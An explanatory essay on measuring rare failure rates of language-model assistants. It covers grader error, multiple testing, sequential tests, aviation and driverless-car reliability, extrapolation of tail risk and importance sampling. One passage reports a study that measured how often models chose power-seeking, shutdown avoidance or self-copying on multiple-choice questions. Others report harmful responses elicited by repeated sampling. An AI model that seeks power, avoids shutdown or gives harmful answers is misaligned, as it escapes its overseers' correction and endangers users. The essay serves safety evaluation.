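The pharmacist can remove the false alarms by reading the 1,010 flagged answers herself. Correcting for them statistically is impractical. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, estimates the true rate as (measured rate − f) / (r − f), and at such a low failure rate she would need to know the false-alarm rate, f, extremely precisely. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 1 in 100,000, people would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 10 million acceptable answers.

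Reading the flagged answers doesn't reveal failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader of AI agents that handle transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. At that recall, 1,000 unflagged answers support an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate, not 0.3%. Without independent human checks, the tester doesn't know the recall, so a report of zero failures gives no limit. The pharmacist could measure recall by adding known overdoses to the answers, though planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's own.

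In recent measurements, model graders differ widely in how often they err and in which direction. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), 20 graders judged conversations between people and AI companions, and they flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9% and GPT-5.4 flagged 26%. A human check of 500 verdicts in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, found that the grader had flagged 43 of 314 safe responses but missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. Other graders err in the opposite direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), three of the four models tested missed human rights violations more often than they raised false alarms. Broadwater and Broadwater's grader caught 76% of the failures that a person identified in a sample of 200 responses. A tester therefore can't assume that one grader errs on the side of caution because another did.

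Responses to deliberate attacks are especially hard to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety graders with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample. The human labelers saw only responses that a fifth grader had already flagged, which excluded the obvious refusals, so the four graders would presumably score better on a complete test. But people judged only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, so counting flags would have overstated the number of harmful responses more than fourfold. Voting among graders was not reliable because their verdicts were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

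A program that compares a number with a table of maximum doses may do much better than any of these graders. For judgments that need more interpretation, even a false-alarm rate of 3% is 30 times the rate in the pharmacist's example. When failures are rare, a model grader is useful for choosing which answers people should read, but its count of failures is not a usable estimate of the failure rate.

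For higher failure rates, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops a pass-or-fail test that allows for the grader's errors. People label a small set of answers to estimate the grader's recall, r, and false-alarm rate, f, and the grader labels a much larger set. A limit of α on the true failure rate becomes a limit of f + (r − f) × α on the flagged rate, which the tester then lowers to allow for uncertainty in both estimates. With a recall of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, a true limit of 1% becomes a flagged rate of 3.73%, while a perfect model would have 3% of its answers flagged. The tester has to distinguish two rates only 0.73 percentage points apart, but 100 human-checked acceptable answers would leave a standard error of 1.7 points on f alone. The paper's main comparison uses a much looser limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the grader. Even there,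 the method beats using the human labels alone only if the grader is good enough.

### Twenty harms at once

Developers test for many harms besides drug overdoses. If a tester spreads 1,000 prompts evenly over 20 kinds of harm and sees no failures, the average failure rate over that mix is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But each harm has only 50 prompts, so the upper limit for each one is 5.8%. If the tester publishes all 20 limits and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one limit is below the true failure rate can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

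The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do for dangerous capabilities. Here it gives each harm 0.25% and raises its limit to 11.3%. It works whether or not the tests are independent. The Šidák correction allows each test slightly more, 1 − 0.95^(1/20) or 0.256%, but *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) warns that it relies on the tests being independent.

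Holm's method loses less statistical power than Bonferroni's and doesn't need independence either. The tester computes a p-value for each harm, the probability of a result at least this good if the failure rate were exactly at the limit. She compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. She should choose the method before seeing the results, because the choice can change the verdict. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one candidate passed its risk test under Holm's method and failed under Bonferroni's, with the same data and risk tolerance.

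Whether a tester needs to correct for multiple comparisons depends on what she will do with the results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) corrects across any set of tests "among which one could have chosen a winner". A developer who tests 20 harms and advertises the ones with good results needs this correction because she is choosing among them. A regulator who permits release only if the model passes all 20 tests, each with its own fixed limit, does not need it, because a model that exceeds the limit for any harm has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that harm.

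### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose the pharmacist wants to support a 1% limit on the failure rate and plans to ask 299 questions, allowing no failures. She finds one failure, so she continues to 473 questions, where the Clopper-Pearson formula allows one. If she finds a second, she continues to 628, where it allows two. An assistant with a 1% failure rate would pass any one of these tests, if it were planned in advance, at most 5% of the time. Extending the test whenever the assistant fails gives it three chances and raises its probability of passing to 9.3%.

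A model that should fail will eventually pass if a tester checks the results enough times. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who continuously checks an ordinary p-value will eventually reject a true hypothesis. Cho and Sun (2026) prove a version of this in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* for AI systems that keep revising an answer until a checker approves it. If every check has at least a 1% chance of giving a misleadingly good result, whatever happened before, then 300 checks have at least a 95% chance of producing one. Retesting patched versions of a model until one passes creates the same problem.

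Always-valid tests solve this problem with a running score. Suppose the pharmacist starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the assistant's failure rate is 1% or more. She might bet that the rate is 0.1%. Each acceptable answer then multiplies her money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each excessive dose multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is exactly 1%, she breaks even on average, and if it is higher, she loses money on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. She can therefore check her total after every answer and stop as soon as it reaches $20, with the usual 5% risk of a false pass. Statisticians call a running score with this property an e-process.

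She would reach $20 after 332 acceptable answers in a row, compared with 299 for the fixed test. Each failure would add about 255 to the number of acceptable answers she needs, but it would not end the test. She could also bet that the assistant never fails. She would then reach $20 after 299 acceptable answers, the same number as the fixed test requires, but she would lose all her money at the first failure.

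Zhou and colleagues use such bets for audits in which the tester also chooses what to examine next based on earlier results. Some of their tests reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. But because the tester looks for difficult cases, the results do not estimate the average failure rate.

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to a developer who deals with each kind of failure as it appears and wants to know when to stop looking for new ones. Their method gives an upper limit on the probability that the next session will show a new kind of failure. The limit is valid at every step, so the developer can stop as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, it was lower than the limit from a standard method that lets the developer check only once. They also extended the method so that labels from a cheap model grader can replace some human labels while the limit stays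 valid.

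## How much testing would a very low failure rate take?

Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a model that people use a billion times would fail about 1,000 times. The more people will use a model, the lower its failure rate has to be, and the more testing it takes to support that rate.

To expect less than one failure over N uses, a developer needs a failure rate below 1/N. By the rule of three, n clean tests support an upper limit of about 3/n on that rate at 95% confidence. Setting 3/n equal to 1/N gives n = 3N, so the developer needs about three times as many clean tests as there will be uses. At 50,000 dosing questions a day, the ibuprofen assistant answers about 18 million a year. The developer would need about 55 million clean tests to expect less than one excessive dose in that year, or 5.5 million if ten a year were acceptable.

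Even 3N clean tests don't show that a year without failures is likely. At a failure rate of exactly 1/N, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 63%. For that chance to be 5%, the failure rate must be about 0.05/N. Supporting that rate takes about 58N clean tests, which is more than a billion for a year of dosing questions.

### Ten billion hours for a flight computer

Aircraft engineers had to do this arithmetic long before language models existed. Critical systems on airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the overall risk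 is higher.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour flight is 10^-9. Such a system fails about once in 10^10 hours, so seeing a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Few projects can afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system. One failure is very weak evidence about a rate. If the copies never failed, the rule of three would require 3 × 10^10 hours of testing to support this failure rate with 95% confidence, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

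### Why fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait

Developers fix the bugs they find, so a program usually improves during testing. A reliability growth model extends this trend to estimate how reliable the latest version is, which might seem to save a lot of testing. Butler and Finelli tried it on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. According to the line they fitted to these results, each fix cut the failure rate by about a factor of four.

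A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 on a 10-hour flight, so its failure rate per input has to be about 3 in 10^15. If the trend continued, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes. But testers have to find a bug before they can fix it, and a bug that causes one failure in 10^14 inputs takes about 10^14 inputs to find. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

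Testing brings diminishing returns at ordinary levels of reliability too. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them helps less. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites records from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

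A fix can also introduce a worse bug than the one it removes. Littlewood's conservative solution treats the repaired program as new and counts only the failure-free running since the last fix. The zero-failure bound then applies again, but with fewer tests.

Another idea is to combine several programs and let them vote, as engineers do with hardware, but Butler and Finelli conclude that showing joint failures to be rare enough would take as much testing as the original problem. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, at least two would fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10^12. Separately written programs don't fail independently, though, because programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs each and failed together much more often than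 independence would imply.

### The exception for slow systems

Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that escapes these enormous test times. The expected time to the first failure in testing is

seconds per test × inputs per mission ÷ allowed probability of failure per mission

Testers cannot do much to speed up the testing of a flight computer that receives ten inputs a second, but when a system receives inputs rarely, they can feed it inputs much faster than they would arrive in use. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the requirement is still a failure probability of 10^-9 over ten hours, a system that receives one input an hour needs about 32 years of testing. One that receives an input a day needs 16 months, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days.

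Butler and Finelli warn that these times are optimistic. Testing takes longer if the system is slow to process each input, and the tester also has to check whether each answer is correct.

Safety systems that act only in an emergency are a practical example. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor might have to work only once in several years, so its reliability requirement is expressed as a probability of failure per demand. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence that this probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. Engineers ran a test of that size on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

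### An even chance of running as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what can be inferred about the future from a period without failures. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). They represented an observer who knows nothing about the system with a prior that makes every value of λ equally likely.

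After t hours without a failure, Bayes' rule makes the observer's belief in each rate proportional to e^(−λt). Scaling these beliefs so that they add up to 1 gives a density of t × e^(−λt). The chance of another s hours without a failure is the average of e^(−λs) over these beliefs:

∫ (from λ = 0 to ∞) e^(−λs) × t × e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s)

A system that has run for some time without a failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, for example, it has an even chance of another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours without one.

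The formula works for numbers of uses as well as hours. After 3N clean tests, the chance of getting through the next N uses without a failure is 3N/4N, or 75%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 19N clean tests. This is fewer than the 58N calculated above because the formula averages over the possible failure rates, while the 58N figure assumes the highest rate still compatible with the tests.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also work out what an observer would have to believe before testing. Suppose a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. In one of their examples, an observer who gives it a 50% chance after the test must have given it a 46% chance beforehand, so the test added only four percentage points. They doubt that a good development process can justify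 such a strong prior belief, because there is little evidence of how often any process produces software this reliable.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because a large fleet has now driven a distance that once looked impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

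Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer if the difference is small. The last column below gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 20%.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to support that rate as a limit | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
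| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety and reliability.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). Both differences are much too large to be due to chance. Large improvements take far fewer miles to detect, and these are much larger than the 20% in Kalra and Paddock's example.

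The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found a similar pattern in data from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because the other companies do not disclose their mileage.

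These results settle the question for injuries on the roads where Waymo drives, but not for deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries, and at the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would be just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and a single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison does not. Analysts have pointed out another limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

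Nearly all of this evidence came after release, from cars carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock had expected uncertainty to remain at release, and recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release a new version of its software, and uses the crash statistics as a check afterwards. The 271 million miles also combine different versions of the software, which Littlewood's conservative rule would not allow.

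Judging the results also took a lot of work. IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and read descriptions of 736 crashes to decide which ones a person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the crashes. The study, *Rise of the machines*, concludes that this method is unsustainable as the number of driverless cars grows.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

Some safety engineers conclude from this that nobody should try to put a number on software reliability. The guidelines for airliner software took roughly that position. They set no numerical requirement for the probability of software errors, on the grounds that no method could estimate it with enough confidence, and prescribed good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice does not show that a program meets the required failure rate.

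*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives a practical reason to estimate the rate anyway. A machine might fail if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails with probability 10^-5 and the backup with probability 10^-2. If engineers treat the program as practically perfect, C looks like the main danger and they'll spend their money improving it. But if the evidence only supports a failure probability of 10^-2 for the program, the program and backup fail together with probability 10^-4 (assuming independence), ten times as often as C. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to show where to spend the money.

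Ashmore, who works at a British defence laboratory, also argues that millions of tests are practical for many small programs. By his figures, 4.61 million tests without a failure are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million. His team's setup ran 320 tests per second on each processor core and spent most of the time checking the answers. Without the checks, it could run about a million per second. He accepts that software is much harder to test when its required failure rate is set per hour, because the same limit would take 4.61 million hours of testing.

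In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their paper from almost 20 years earlier and found that its basic message still held, but that cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible. The main doubts had therefore shifted to whether the tests reflected real use and whether the program judging the answers could be trusted. The lowest failure probability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone is willing to pay for. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading of their work that it can never be below 10^-4 or 10^-5.

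They also argued, against the opponents of quantification, that a calculation is useful when it shows there is little reason to be confident in a system before its release. The logic seems right to me, but the result is useful only if somebody is prepared to delay or restrict the release because of it.

### What carries over to language models

A chat assistant is more like the reactor's shutdown software than a flight computer, because each conversation is a separate demand. A developer can also run thousands of identical copies at once. If an answer takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies could answer 3 million dosing questions in a little over eight hours, enough to support a limit of one in a million if none of the answers fails. With 10,000 copies, the 3 billion tests for a limit of one in a billion would take about five weeks, compared with more than a century for the flight computer. However,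 one failure in a billion answers is a much looser requirement than the flight computer's 3 in 10^15 inputs.

Parallel testing saves time, but it doesn't reduce the total computing needed. The 3N result means that tests covering a year of use need about three times as much computing as the use itself, if a test takes as much computing as a real answer. A developer can afford that for a trial with a few thousand users. For a popular assistant, it would mean spending three times the cost of running the service for a year before anyone had used it, then repeating the tests for each new version if the developer follows Littlewood's rule. Models that work on a task for hours are even harder to test, because each test also takes hours.

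Checking the answers is probably a bigger obstacle. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each of 3 million answers would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A model grader is much faster, but people still have to check how many failures it misses. The developer also needs 3 million questions that represent real use. At 50,000 questions a day, the developer would need two months of records to test a single failure limit of one in a million, and three years of records to run the 55 million tests for a year of use.

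A developer could reduce testing by adding a simple safeguard. Littlewood considers a complex main system with a backup simple enough that it may have no faults. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup is faulty, the two together fail on at most one demand in a million. This assumes that the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, which is easier to defend than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. For the ibuprofen assistant, the backup could be a short program that compares each dose with a table of maximum doses. Ashmore's team could test all of a program's roughly 134 million possible inputs within a day, so the comparison should be easy to check. Finding the dose, the child's weight and the medicine's concentration in ordinary text is harder. If another language model does that part,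 the backup is no longer simple, and it may misread the same questions as the assistant.

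## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

Counting failures takes about three failure-free tests for every use that a developer wants to cover, which is rarely practical for a popular assistant. Researchers have tried two approaches that need fewer tests. One measures how close each test question came to causing a failure and extrapolates the trend to rarer questions. The other steers the sampling toward failures, or models the computation that leads to them, and then infers how often they would normally occur. Both approaches assume that the test questions come from the same mix as those in real use.

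### How close a question comes to a failure

Suppose the pharmacist asks the ibuprofen assistant one question about a four-year-old and one about a baby, and both answers are safe. If she asked each question a million times, she might get one excessive dose for the four-year-old and 10,000 for the baby. She can't detect this difference from one safe answer to each question.

A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a sampled response to it shows the failure. It is one in a million for the four-year-old and 1% for the baby. The failure rate over a mix of queries is the average of their elicitation probabilities.

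Harmful requests often have a small but nonzero probability of eliciting a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested several models on 313 harmful requests. With one response per request at the least random setting, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 responses per request at a more random setting, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

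Measuring a probability of one in a million by repeated sampling takes millions of responses. A tester who picks one specific bad answer in advance can instead calculate its probability without sampling any responses. The model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, if an answer has ten tokens and each has a probability of 25%, the answer has a probability of 0.25^10, or about one in a million. This calculation doesn't include other wordings of the same bad answer.

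### Extending a line through the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. They convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extending the line gives the scores to expect from rarer queries, and reversing the scoring formula turns those scores back into probabilities, which can never exceed 100%.

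The example below uses two points instead of the ten. The "1-in-100 query" has an elicitation probability that only 1% of queries reach or exceed.

| Query | −ln p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 10^-6 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 10^-4 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

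The score rises by 0.41 with each tenfold step in rarity. Each step therefore multiplies the exponent of p by two-thirds, so 10^-6 becomes 10^-4, then 10^-2.67, then 10^-1.78.

The forecast also gives the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of many queries once. If 100,000 queries followed this line exactly, that chance would be about 10%, and more than half of it would come from the ten riskiest queries. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly produce no failures.

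The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of only three shapes. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a value x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−tiny) is almost exactly the tiny number itself. So S(x) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β), and taking logarithms gives ln S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β, a straight line. One query in n exceeds the score at which S(x) = 1/n, and that score is μ + β × ln n. If the highest scores in a sample behave like Gumbel draws, the upper tail of the individual scores inherits the same line.

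The theory doesn't determine which of the three shapes applies. Only the Gumbel gives a straight line, since the other two have a heavier tail or a fixed maximum. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training. When developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of the model's average −ln p on real text tends to fall along a straight line. Searching more queries for the highest p is also a kind of optimization, so it might follow a similar law. They offer this as intuition, and the evidence for the line is mainly how well it forecasts.

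### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous chemical or biological information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all far behind today's models. In most of the experiments, a query's elicitation probability was the probability that the model would give one specified harmful answer. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecast with the actual highest.

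The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of just the top ten, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average to bring the overall average to 1.7 orders of magnitude. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten.

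Forecasts from the line were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to a factor of about 22 with 1,000.

The line was more accurate at forecasting how often a query would exceed some threshold probability, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than three for the simpler method. The forecasts also worked for a less artificial definition of failure. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere in them. The average error for the riskiest query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because the probabilities were much larger, which left less room for error.

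They also tested ordinary use, without an attacker. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company might give a sales or health assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the test set had raised the probability of the bad choice above 50%, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.19 orders of magnitude on average. The researchers point out that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it does when it can act freely.

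These results cover forecasts to at most 900 times the size of the test set, or just under three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six powers of ten, about twice the extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, whereas Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more.

### Few points and missing kinds of failure

Ten queries determine the forecast, so chance strongly influences it. If the 1-in-1,000 query in the worked example had an elicitation probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would drop from 1.7% to about 0.3%. If it had been 3 in 10,000, the forecast would be about 6%. We should expect errors of this size because a test set of 1,000 queries contains, on average, one 1-in-1,000 query.

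*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast error into parts. One part is noise, whose distribution differs between models only in scale. The noise usually makes the forecast too high, because the method assigns the top scores a fixed rarity and on average they are rarer than that. Another part arises when the true tail curves away from the line. This can make the forecast too high or too low, and a bigger test set may not fix it at the sizes people use.

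The most important case for safety is when real use includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. Suppose one question in 5,000 comes with a photograph of a foreign bottle with a different concentration, and the assistant names an excessive dose for half of these. A test set of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of containing no such photograph. The scores on the other questions could still lie on a perfect line that forecasts 0.2% for the 1-in-10,000 query, when the real figure is 50%. At 50,000 questions a day, these photographs would lead the assistant to give about five parents an excessive dose every day. The test has the same mix of questions as real use, but it is too small to reliably include these photographs.

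Schwarzer and Niekum found that this method can fail badly on natural inputs. They took real users' prompts that a filter had marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they extrapolated less than tenfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. These results are stronger evidence about ordinary use than the original experiments, in which one model wrote all the queries for a topic from the same instructions.

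No formula can forecast rare failures well if the scores on common inputs carry little information about the scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment part from the test part. They let training lower risk scores but block changes that would raise them, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming worse.

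In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version gave a median improvement of a factor of 3.3. The training needs examples of the rare kinds of input, so it seems unlikely to help with a kind that nobody has collected.

### Sampling where the failures are

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) poses a more general problem, called low probability estimation. The tester has a model, a precisely specified input distribution and a yes-or-no property of the output. The task is to estimate the probability that an output has this property when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

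Importance sampling estimates the rate of rare failures by drawing test inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and correcting for the change. If an input has probability p(x) in the real distribution and q(x) in the new one, a failure on that input has a weight of p(x)/q(x). The average of these weights over all tests, counting each passed test as zero, estimates the real failure rate. The estimate is correct on average, provided that the new distribution can produce every input that could cause a failure.

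For example, suppose one dosing question in 10,000 comes with a photograph of a foreign bottle, and the assistant fails on 10% of these and on nothing else. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so a test of 1,000 random questions would almost certainly find no failures. The pharmacist instead makes half of her 1,000 questions photograph questions and sees about 50 failures. Photograph questions are 5,000 times as common in her test as in real use, so she gives each failure a weight of 1/5,000. Her estimate is 50 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 14%. She would need about 5 million random questions to see 50 failures.

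The correction is only as accurate as the probabilities used in it. If one question in 2,000 actually comes with a photograph, her estimate is five times too low.

Importance sampling can also go wrong when the new mix includes too few of the questions that cause some of the failures. Suppose that one question in 1,000 asks for the dose in teaspoons and the assistant fails on 1% of those, which doubles the true failure rate to 2 in 100,000. The pharmacist's test contains 500 questions without photographs, which have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing the teaspoon problem. In the other 99.5% of cases, she estimates a rate of about 1 in 100,000, with no sign that she has missed half the failures. If she does find a teaspoon failure, it has a weight of about 2, and her estimate rises to about 1 in 500. Her estimates would be right on average if she repeated the test many times, but she will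 run it only once.

A tester can apply the same idea to the model's responses instead of its inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks* keeps the query fixed, samples responses from a version of the model altered to make harmful responses more likely, and weights each harmful response by how much less likely it is under the original model. The estimates mostly agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

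Long responses make the weights harder to control, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. A 1% difference per token, always in the same direction, compounds to a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a modified copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, and penalize the copy for drifting too far from the original when the weights become unstable. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10^-9, using GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. For events that depended on particular tokens appearing in the output and were rarer than one in 10 million, the method was over 800 times as efficient as random sampling on average, even after counting the computation used to train the copy.

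*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to benchmark questions that models now nearly always get right. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million questions with uniform sampling. The method uses early results to identify the kinds of question models tend to get wrong, then samples more of those. This works because failures cluster, but the early results must include some failures or near misses.

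Schwarzer and Niekum raise a different concern, that these methods cause many failures on purpose. A wrong dose that only the pharmacist reads does no harm, but a failure could be dangerous if the model under test can send messages or run programs.

### Extrapolating from inside the model

Importance sampling works only if it can find failures to weight. Wu and Hilton give an extreme case where it can't, a hypothetical model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that no known method can reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers. A method based on how the model computes its output might therefore succeed where a search fails.

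Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the chance of rare failures from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to its output. Just before choosing a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and at the least random setting it outputs the token with the highest score. One simple method is to record how far the unwanted token's score is below the highest on each test input, fit a normal distribution to these gaps, and calculate the chance that the gap disappears and the model outputs the unwanted token.

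The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If the average gap is five standard deviations, a normal distribution gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million. A heavier-tailed distribution with the same average and spread (a Student-t with five degrees of freedom) gives about 7 in 10,000, more than 2,000 times higher.

Their better method splits each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the unwanted token. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, in which case some combinations would never occur in practice.

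The researchers compared the methods on language models with one, two and four layers, which are much smaller than modern models. They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of computer code, with each token drawn independently. A "failure" meant that the model's next token was one particular token, which had a true probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and the researchers obtained the true probabilities by running it about 4.3 billion times. Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombined activations. The normal distribution was barely better than making the same well-chosen guess every time.

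### Splitting a rare failure into steps

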